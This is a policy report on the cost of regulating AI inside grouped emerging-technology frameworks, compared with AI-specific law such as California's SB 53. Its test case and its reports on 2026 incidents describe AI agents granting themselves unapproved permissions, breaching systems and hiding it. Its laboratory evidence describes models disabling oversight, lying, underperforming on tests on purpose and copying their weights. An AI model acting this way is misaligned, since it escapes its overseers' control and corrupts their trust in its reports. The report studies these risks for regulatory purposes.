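# The cost of regulating AI as one item in a basket of emerging technologies

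## What does it mean to regulate AI as one emerging technology among many?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) partly through instruments that cover a group of new technologies. Export-control laws, investment rules, national security strategies and United Nations resolutions list AI alongside quantum computing, biotechnology and other fields, and often treat them all the same way. Some legislatures have also passed laws for AI alone. The grouped approach may overlook risks particular to the most capable AI systems, above all the risk that people lose control of them, though the grouping may not be the reason.

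Two American documents show the difference between treating AI as one technology among many and treating it separately. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) lists "AI and autonomy" among fourteen critical and emerging technologies, alongside advanced manufacturing, biotechnology and quantum information. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), deals only with AI models. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious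 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Besides differing in scope, the strategy sets research and security priorities for federal agencies, while SB 53 places duties on companies. If one document covers something the other omits, the cause could be the grouping of AI with other technologies, the kind of document, or politics. Telling these causes apart requires some care with terms.

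### Terms

Emerging technology here means a fast-developing technology whose effects people expect to be large but cannot yet describe with confidence. This is close to common usage. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Emerging Technology*, a University of Cambridge reference page, collects fifteen definitions. The most detailed, by Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, requires radical novelty, relatively fast growth and an impact that lies mostly in the future. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, refers to "risks and benefits that are not yet fully known". All fifteen concern a technology's newness, its growth, its promise or the state of knowledge about it, rather than how it might do harm. Two technologies can therefore share the label and have no hazard in common.

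It is arguable whether AI even counts as an emerging technology. The institute's own definition requires that a technology lack an established base of knowledge, technology or applications. Yet leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users by February 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about what the next models will be able to do, and it is enough for AI to qualify as emerging under most of the other definitions.

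A grouped framework is a law, list, strategy or resolution that covers AI together with other technologies. An AI-specific framework is a law, order or process written for AI alone. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means able to perform a wide variety of tasks. Because the most capable models change over time, a statute needs a way to identify them. SB 53 uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

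Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. The difference matters for lawyers because misuse has a human perpetrator, whom the law can deter, exclude or punish, while loss of control need not have one. Bengio and colleagues point out that the two can overlap, because somebody could deliberately direct a system to undermine human control. They say the more common concern is that a system would do so because its goals conflict with what its developers or users intended. They also report that experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. Some think them implausible, and others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction.

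Loss of control also comes in degrees. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from open sources, called the term "poorly defined to date". The study reports a three-step scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. A deviation causes some harm, but its consequences stay below the national level. Bounded loss of control causes severe damage that people can contain, but with difficulty. Strict loss of control is permanent and the most severe.

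Autonomy means acting without step-by-step human direction, and policy documents apply the word to two different things. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, and the dispute about it concerns who may be killed and who is responsible. An autonomous general-purpose model pursues a task, such as repairing a program, through many unsupervised steps, and the worry is what else it might do along the way. The two need not overlap, since an autonomous weapon can run on narrow software that does nothing else, and a general-purpose model can work for hours on tasks unrelated to weapons. A rule that keeps a human in charge of targeting may therefore do nothing about a model that rewrites its own permissions, even if a policy document covers both under a heading such as "AI and autonomy".

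### How a category could hide a risk

There are at least four ways a shared category could lead regulators to overlook a risk, and they require different kinds of evidence.

The simplest effect of grouping technologies together is on vocabulary. People who draft policy for a dozen technologies need words that fit all of them, such as advantage, theft, investment and supply chain, so a hazard that only one technology presents may not be named at all. The Institute for Manufacturing lists four policy domains that deal with emerging technologies: research and innovation, industrial, trade and university policy. It does not list safety regulation. Anyone can check a policy instrument for such omissions by reading it.

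A grouped framework may also be designed around a hostile outsider. Security law usually treats the domestic developer as the party to protect and the foreign buyer, spy or terrorist as the threat. That approach suits the theft of weapon designs or of model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run a trained model. It is a poor fit when the danger comes from the developer's own system and there is no adversary.

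Duties can also start too late. Export rules take effect when something crosses a border, and product rules when it goes on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the late start to assumptions lawmakers borrowed from product regulation: that development and deployment happen at separate times, that risk comes from use by outsiders, and that obligations begin at market entry. But all the rules Kwon and Casper examined were written for AI (the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, the California and New York statutes and a federal bill), so drafters can evidently set a late trigger even when they regulate AI separately from other technologies.

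The last possibility is that an office responsible for fourteen technologies must divide its specialists among them and may end up with nobody who can test an AI model. This is a plausible conjecture that only budgets and staff lists could confirm. A wide remit might even help, if a large agency can afford technical staff that a small AI office cannot.

### What research on framing and metaphor shows

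Policy scholars have studied how a label could affect a rule. They use "frame" for an account of what is wrong and what might fix it. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, applied this idea to AI as an emerging technology. She read 49 policy documents published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks in the European Union and the United States. She looked for two common frames in technology policy, one presenting technology as a source of growth and national competitiveness and the other as a means of solving social problems such as disease and climate change.

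She found both, usually side by side and with almost no discussion of whether they are compatible. The competitiveness frame came with familiar remedies, such as research funding and skilled workers, and a fear of falling behind other countries. It also tended to lead the documents to present regulation as a burden on innovation. The main exception was the European Commission, which described its ethical and legal framework as a competitive asset.

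This is good evidence about rhetoric but weaker evidence about law, because Ulnicane did not trace what governments went on to enact and leaves that to later research. Grouping is also hard to blame for the competitiveness frame, since the frame appeared in documents she chose for their strong focus on AI policy as a whole. It can take hold without a list of fourteen technologies. She also leaves open how the frames for AI compare with those for biotechnology, neurotechnology or quantum computing, the comparison that would bear most directly on grouped frameworks.

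In *AI is Like…*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI, from "tool" and "product" to "weapon", "alien" and "critical strategic asset". He argues that such terms can influence what inventors build, which effects scholars study, which problems reach the regulatory agenda, which policy tools seem natural, and how legislatures and courts apply the law. For example, the US military for over a decade described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, and Maas connects this with the military's larger role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. In another of his examples, treating AI as a product makes product-safety law look like the obvious model, although that law does not address risks during development.

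The most useful idea in the review for judging grouped frameworks is what Maas calls governance misspecification. A law defines what it covers by a term or number that stands in for the real concern, and then the technology changes so that the term or number no longer matches that concern. His examples include the American export thresholds of the 1990s for "high-performance computers", which treated a fast-changing technology as static. AI-specific laws can have the same problem. SB 53 uses a figure of 10^26 operations as a stand-in for dangerous capability. The legislature seems to have recognized the risk, since the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definition.

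Historical cases of this kind cannot show what would have happened under another name. The United States might well have set up a cyber command even if nobody had ever said "cyberspace". Controlled evidence comes from psychology, where the best-known work concerns crime. For *Metaphors We Think With*, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal virus infecting a city or a literal beast preying on it. Those who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and prevent its spread, and those who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and cage or kill it. The researchers then had people read a report that described crime as either a virus or a beast, and found the same pattern in their answers. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reports a later series of experiments in which people compared a set of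 options. The metaphor still affected their choice, and very few of them thought that it had played an important part.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) disputed this in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* They argued that the design left room for other explanations, partly because it lacked a version of the text without any metaphor, and ran four experiments to fix this. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, however, reports a successful replication of the original studies with new data. Even if the effect is real, it is limited. Maas notes that most participants in the 2011 study preferred law-and-order measures under both metaphors, and the "virus" wording only made the majority smaller.

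It is hard to generalize from these experiments to legislation, because the participants spent only a few minutes reading about a fictitious town, while a drafting committee has lawyers, lobbyists and months of hearings. The experiments also did not test whether people overlook one item's distinctive danger when they see it in a list. Research on AI has not closed the gap. *From tools to thieves* (2025) used metaphors from a large sample of the public to measure how people perceive AI, but did not study how legislators write rules. The literature makes it reasonable to suspect that a label influences the rules that follow from it, but it does not measure the size of that influence or establish that grouping AI with other technologies has such an effect. Evidence for a grouping effect has to come from the regulatory instruments themselves.

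### Four checks

No statute or treaty provides a standard test for comparing instruments that regulate AI alone with those that group it with other technologies. This report compares them using four questions of its own.

1. Does the instrument name the hazard?
2. Does it bind the actor who can prevent it?
3. Does it apply when the hazard arises?
4. Does it give some body the means to test and act?

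To satisfy the first question, the text should describe, in whatever words, an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. A general reference to "safety" or "risk" is not enough. SB 53 includes such a description twice, in its definition of catastrophic risk and in its requirement that large developers explain how they manage the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

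Before a model is released, only its developer can prevent loss of control, because nobody else can retrain the model, narrow its permissions or shut it down. Duties on exporters or foreign investors affect only those developers that export something or take foreign money. The hazard can arise during training and during internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper define as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. A rule that takes effect at release is too late to cover either stage.

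The fourth question is about public capacity, meaning access to the model or to test results, staff who understand them, and the power to require changes. SB 53 does less well here. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Kwon and Casper point out that the office doesn't get the underlying evaluation data and has no independent way to verify the summaries.

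The four questions measure how well an instrument covers one hazard. They do not show whether a rule is worth its burden on developers or whether officials enforce it. An instrument can also fail all four and still serve its intended purpose.

### The test case

The questions are easier to apply to a specific case. Suppose a US developer has trained a frontier model but has not released it. Engineers at the company use it as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. They ask it to speed up a program and tell it not to change the servers' access controls. The model changes them anyway and gives itself permissions that nobody approved. No outsider has used the model, its weights have not left the company, nobody has sold or exported anything, and nobody is injured.

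Something close to this test case has happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), an internal research model was among the agents that exploited a weakness in the company's testing infrastructure. The agents went on to breach Hugging Face, an outside software platform. OpenAI later reported that some of its agents had tried to conceal their behaviour, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue* (2026) recounts. The test case is milder and stops at the company's own servers, so only rules that in some way cover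 internal use can apply.

Internal use of AI is already hard to regulate. Kwon and Casper explain that developers often run internal versions with fewer safeguards and wider access, including the ability to write code and start training runs. Internal systems also don't generate the complaints, press reports and outside research that released products do, unless the company or an employee speaks up.

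On Apollo Research's scale, the test case is at most a deviation. It falls well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues use the term, because the engineers can still revoke the permissions and switch the model off. The case is useful because they list evading oversight among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, and a rule that applies at this stage, rather than only after a catastrophe, can still change the outcome. But the case is biased because it involves neither misuse nor theft, the hazards that export controls and security strategies are better suited to address. A grouped framework that fails this test may still do well against a foreign intelligence service trying to copy the weights.

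### What counts as a cost of grouping

A grouped framework that doesn't cover the test case has a gap, but calling that gap a cost of grouping requires a comparison with what the same authority could have written for AI alone. An export law, for example, imposes duties when technology goes to a foreign person or place, so it would not cover a model on a domestic server even if it applied only to AI. Similarly, a strategy for AI alone would place no duties on companies, because strategies don't impose duties.

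A gap also doesn't count against the basket approach if AI-specific rules leave it too. SB 53 and the federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined were both written specifically for AI, and both leave gaps. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The model in the test case has injured nobody, so the developer would have to report it only under another heading. One such heading covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but it applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The federal bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment could not apply to the test case.

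A gap in AI regulation would count as a cost of grouping if it resulted from covering several technologies at once. A drafter might leave out loss of control because the term made no sense for the other technologies on the list, or choose a trigger that suited laboratory equipment but not software. An agency might have the legal power to examine a model but no staff able to do it, because its specialists work on other fields. A legislature might also put off a law on frontier AI because it believed a grouped framework had dealt with the matter. This displacement is the hardest cost to prove, because it requires evidence of what legislators believed and what they would otherwise have passed. Any of these costs would still have to be weighed against what governments gain by grouping.

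## Why do governments group AI with other technologies?

Lists that group AI with other technologies spread within about seven years. Section 1758 of the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the president to run a regular process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. In 2020, the White House published a *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, which listed AI with energy, quantum information science, semiconductors, space and other fields. NATO agreed on its own list in 2021. The National Science and Technology Council (2024), which coordinates science policy across US agencies, later divided each area on the American list into subfields. In Britain, the Government Office for Science's *Helping government to understand the technologies of the future* (2025) describes a taxonomy of more than 350 technologies in eight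 families, with a definition for each.

Governments gave different reasons for grouping AI with other technologies. The White House wanted to stop China and Russia from stealing technology and diverting it to their armed forces. The British office wanted civil servants to use the same words for the same things, and its taxonomy places no duties on anyone. The general case for grouping is stronger than either motive suggests.

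### Acting before the effects are known

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why regulation is hard to time, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a society can still change its course but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, attributes the later difficulty to the people and companies that by then have an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

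A list lets officials act early with little effort. They can draw it up without knowing which technology will matter, and correct it when they learn more. Collingridge favoured decisions that could be corrected later. Genus and Stirling add that, early on, the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may concern a class of similar decisions rather than the technology at hand, which is close to a rationale for grouping. Collingridge's dilemma also arises in several fields. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) applies it to quantum technology, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies it to AI, where many risks became apparent only after the systems were in wide use.

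Parson's review of about forty years of environmental and safety regulation weakens this argument because it separates new technologies from new ways of causing harm. When a new industrial process emits a familiar pollutant, regulators already know what to measure and limit. Cases were slowest and most contentious when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm, such as the destruction of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons. Parson expects new mechanisms to predict trouble better than new technologies do. If that is right, a list of emerging technologies groups them by the wrong property. It can put a quantum sensor, whose main danger is that a rival army might buy it, next to an AI model that might evade its developer's control.

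A separate law for AI would not automatically solve this problem. Parson warns that some names, including "nanotechnology", "synthetic biology" and "AI" itself, apply to activities with very different risks, so controls based on the name cover too much or too little. A law on "AI" therefore still has to specify which mechanism of harm it is meant to prevent.

Frontier AI also fits poorly with Collingridge's picture of one early stage followed by one late stage. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI, so existing products are hard to change, yet each new model may have abilities nobody has seen before. Putting AI on a list in 2020 did not give anyone early control over a model trained in 2026, because that requires a rule that applies anew to each model.

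### Shared tools and scarce staff

Grouping AI with other technologies saves governments work. An official reviewing an export licence or a foreign investment asks much the same questions about a quantum sensor, a DNA synthesiser and an AI chip: who is buying it, who owns the buyer, where it will go and what a hostile army could do with it. A ministry can train its staff once and give companies a single point of contact. A country of a few million people might not regulate these technologies at all if it had to run a separate regime for each.

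One list can also serve several policies. The National Science and Technology Council suggests that agencies consult the American list when they plan research, compete for international talent or protect sensitive technology from theft and misuse. The University of California, Irvine reproduces such a list on its research website, where its scientists can look up both AI and biotechnology.

The British taxonomy addresses a more basic problem. According to the Government Office for Science, officials were using different terms for identical or overlapping technologies, which was holding back work between departments. The office gives the example of discussing whether AI, neural networks or machine learning is the most important technology, which is pointless because neural networks are a type of machine learning and machine learning is a type of AI. More than 150 experts helped build the taxonomy,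 and the office plans to update it regularly. The office's team also scans for "technology surprise", its term for a disruptive and unexpected development. A team that watches hundreds of technologies has a better chance of noticing one than a team that watches only AI.

These savings apply more to procedure than to technical judgement. Someone who can assess a DNA synthesiser won't necessarily know how to find out whether a language model behaves differently when it detects a test. *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and global security, recommends that agencies be able to evaluate claims about AI capabilities without relying entirely on companies' assurances. This requires AI specialists, although they could work inside a shared agency. The common procedures also depend on examining an outsider, such as a buyer, an investor or a visiting researcher,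 and there is no outsider in the test case.

### Dangers where technologies meet

Some dangers arise only when two technologies are used together, and separate regulators may each see only part of the danger. The Federation of American Scientists held workshops on AI's connections with biosecurity, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and the military, and concluded that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor".

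Biology is a good example. A general-purpose model might help somebody who wants to make a dangerous virus interpret the scientific literature, plan experiments and work out why they failed. The person would still need genetic material, which a supplier might synthesise to order, and the equipment and skill to grow the virus. Legitimate scientists value the same help. The federation points out that a system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset may also make harmful experiments easier.

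The federation uses a standard national security formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. In the case of the virus, a more capable model increases the threat because more people could attempt the attack. Poor screening of DNA orders is a vulnerability, and a weak public health system makes the consequences worse. Since the factors multiply, a government can offset an increase in one by reducing another. If a new model gives unusually good laboratory advice, tighter checks on DNA orders become more valuable, but an AI regulator with no authority over DNA suppliers could not order them.

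But a law written for AI alone can handle the AI part of the problem. SB 53 already covers expert-level help with a biological weapon, and a separate law could require suppliers to screen DNA orders. The two regulators would need to share information, but a common list does not by itself make them do so. The virus example is also a case of misuse. The federation associates loss of control with a different view of AI, which it calls "autonomous power". On that view, weak oversight of a powerful system could make the system itself the threat, even without a second technology.

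A less familiar example, from December 2026, involves AI and quantum computing. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that are impractical for ordinary computers to solve but that a large enough quantum computer could. In response, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the NIST standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several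 years from now.

A defence designed against quantum computers thus turned out to protect against discoveries made with AI, and the US government already had a programme for adopting it. President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the transition. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, described the AI discoveries as a threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" and called for the transition to accelerate immediately. It warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, which means that delay exposes more information whichever technology breaks the encryption first. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, that supported the government's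 guidance the same day.

The announcements did not mean that encryption had failed. In a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices, the NSA judged that recent AI advances presented no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Two days before the companies' announcement, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

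This is probably the best evidence for grouping, since an official who followed only quantum computing or only AI would have missed half the reason to hurry. Yet the NSA could respond without a category of emerging technologies, because its job includes protecting codes from any attacker, whatever the technology, which groups threats by what they endanger rather than by how new they are.

It could also be a mistake to treat the two threats as one. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in production, but it showed that such a scheme may still be vulnerable to mathematics discovered with AI. The government learned of the December weaknesses because the companies tested their own models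 and reported what they found. Their statement cites no law requiring them to do so.

### Learning from earlier technologies

Policymakers who regard AI as unique may repeat mistakes that others made with earlier technologies. Ulnicane, Eke, Knight and colleagues (2021) make this case in *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, based on an analysis of AI policy documents. The documents differed on how unusual AI is. A US report from 2016 compared its risks to those of "most transformative technologies", while a European Parliament document from the same year rejected the internet and mobile phones even as starting points for thinking about AI. The researchers accept that every technology has some unique features, but argue that emerging technologies share enough, including fast growth and uncertain effects, for lessons to carry over.

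Ulnicane and colleagues draw six lessons, mostly about who should take part in decisions and what the decisions should aim for. For example, they recommend that governments involve civil society as well as companies, and warn that business interests can capture forums meant for the public. Another of their lessons is that decades of work on the ethics of computing would be a better guide for AI than medical ethics, from which AI ethics has borrowed heavily. Medical ethics concentrates on protecting patients and assumes that the underlying research is desirable, an assumption they think is much weaker for AI.

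None of the six lessons deals with how to keep a powerful system under control, but Parson's cases come closer. In the early 1970s, biologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because some experts feared that modified organisms could spread catastrophically. The work resumed under stricter laboratory rules after experts assessed the risk. Parson thinks such control was possible partly because public funding gave governments influence over the research and the scientists belonged to a small, close-knit community. Nuclear power and civil aviation relied on several layers of protection and on technically competent operators. Parson considers both successes but is less sure about recombinant DNA, where the absence of a disaster might have been luck. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they are mostly private companies, so governments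 cannot control the work by attaching conditions to research grants.

Secrecy has precedents as well. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts that in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to adopt a voluntary moratorium on publishing about nuclear science. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the methods behind their cryptographic findings but defended continuing the research, arguing that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

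Legislators can learn from all these cases without writing a grouped law. Drafters of a statute on frontier AI can study nuclear safety, and can adapt its lessons more closely if the rule does not also have to suit biotechnology. The view that AI is an ordinary technology does not necessarily favour grouping either. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) contrasts AI with space travel and early cyberspace, arguing that AI mostly transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover. That is a reason to leave medical AI to medical regulators and financial AI to financial regulators, rather than put both in a category with quantum computing.

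### Easier agreement

Broad terms can help governments agree. Many governments see AI as a race, and even their experts disagree about how dangerous it will become. A government can sign a text on "new and emerging technologies" without accepting limits on its own AI industry, and countries without such an industry can use the same text to raise other technologies that worry them. The text may also establish regular meetings or reports that states can later use to discuss AI specifically. Broad terms also remain usable when vocabulary changes. The NSA's joint statement calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, but still counts it among "emerging technologies".

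The drawback is that governments may agree on the phrase while having different dangers in mind. One delegation might be thinking of terrorists with drones and another of a rival's military AI, while neither is considering loss of control over AI. A broad declaration could also reduce the pressure for anything more specific. Ulnicane and colleagues cite an argument that voluntary ethics codes gave policymakers a reason not to pursue binding rules for AI. Whether grouped declarations have the same effect is unknown.

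More specific agreements are possible. *Architecture Without an Architect?* notes that red lines and bans have historically been more effective, although they require states to specify the harm they want to avoid. One such measure that appears to be gaining support concerns military AI in nuclear command and control. It covers a specific technology and use, but would not apply to a general-purpose model that escapes its developer's control.

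## How do the risks of frontier AI differ from those of the other technologies?

Putting AI on a list with other technologies matters mainly because they are dangerous in different ways. The table compares frontier AI with three technologies that governments often group with it. Engineered biology here means deliberately altered organisms, including viruses. A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight.

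| | Frontier AI | Quantum computing | Engineered biology | Hypersonic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does harm need a hostile user? | No. Misuse does, but loss of control does not | Mostly yes: somebody has to attack the codes | No. An organism can escape by accident | Yes, apart from test accidents |
| Where does the hazard first arise? | On the developer's servers, in training and internal use | Where an adversary collects or decrypts secret data | In the laboratory | Where armed forces deploy the missile |
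| Can it be copied? | Yes, the weights are a file | The algorithms can, the machine cannot | Yes, organisms reproduce and genetic sequences are data | The designs can, the missile cannot |
| Do borders matter? | For chips and guarded weights, but not for published weights or an accident at home | For equipment | For samples and equipment, but little for an epidemic | For parts and finished missiles |
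| How fast does capability change? | Within months | Over years | Unevenly, often over years | Over years |

Quantum computers and hypersonic missiles raise similar problems for a regulator. A quantum computer able to break today's encryption would harm nobody until a hostile user decrypted other people's secrets with it. Such users include the spies who already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. For either technology, a government has much of the information it needs if it knows who is buying the parts and who controls the finished product. AI differs from these two technologies in every row of the table, and biology differs in much of it.

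### Abilities that appear in training

Engineers choose the range and speed of a missile before they build it, but developers do not choose the abilities of a frontier model in the same way. A developer adjusts billions of numbers in the model to train it to predict words in an enormous body of text, and then rewards it for good answers and completed tasks. The resulting abilities do not follow from a specification, so even the developer has to discover them by testing.

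Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* why these tests are hard to design. A program that scores credit applications has one task, so a tester can hold back some past cases, run the program on them and count the errors, and others can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task, so testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning and must then judge how well the results carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues describe one study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models.

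Wang and colleagues consider the model itself a poor target for regulation because one model can draft contracts, write children's stories and repair software. The features all its uses share are technical, such as training compute, and are weak indicators of any particular harm. They would rather regulate uses, which makes sense for biased hiring, where the harm depends on the use. This approach works less well for loss of control. The engineers in the test case wanted a faster program, and the danger came from the model doing something they had told it not to do.

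Frontier AI also differs in how it can be copied. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, and users can remove many of the safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Guarding one company's weights may therefore delay the spread of cyber skills by only a few months.

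Unlike an unfinished missile, an unreleased AI model can help build the next one. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems that are more capable than anything they offer the public. Outsiders struggle to judge what those systems do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The assessment suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at the company, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret much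 of the redacted evidence.

### How fast the models change

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR tests models on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

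A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. If the newer trend continued, a law that took two years to pass would apply to models with about a hundred times the horizon of those legislators had in mind when they started.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual figures. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The blogger could not test whether METR had biased the results by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and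 found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Models are also weaker at work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful, though the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard the group sets for employees. A model can cause an accident without meeting that standard, but these results are a reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of dependable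 work.

### What loss of control would require

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system must have the necessary capabilities, it must tend to use them against people's intentions, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so.

They list seven relevant capabilities. The system might need to plan and act over long periods, deceive people, infer what people believe and intend, and persuade them to act. It might also need to recognise its own situation, such as being tested, evade monitoring, and make and maintain copies of itself. Experts disagree on which combination would be enough. The definitions refer only to what a system does, not to whether it is conscious.

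Most of the report's evidence comes from laboratories. In one experiment, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when questioned. In other experiments, models did worse than usual on capability tests after reading that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. At least one model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. These results are weak grounds for predicting ordinary behaviour, because the researchers designed the situations to test whether such behaviour was possible. The models also usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

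The second condition, the tendency to act against people's intentions, can arise when training rewards something slightly different from what the developer wants, even if no one has built a malicious system. In one study, human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

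Opportunity, the third condition, depends on how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has few ways to copy itself, whereas an agent with access to cloud computing has more. Developers can change this condition most easily, by withholding access or permissions, but that may make the system less useful.

Experts also disagree about how likely each of the three conditions is. Sceptics argue that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues, who do not try to settle the disagreement, concluded in February that systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but well below the level needed for loss of control, and that the evidence was insufficient to tell how far these capabilities would develop.

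Other accounts describe different ways of losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could cause people to lose control without an AI system gaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. A law that covered only systems with hostile goals would miss both cases.

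### The evidence from 2026

Events since February have made the laboratory evidence look less artificial. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own agents, most of them from May or June. The company often took months to discover or disclose them. The four cases it added that week were all from June, and it did not learn of three of them until August or September.

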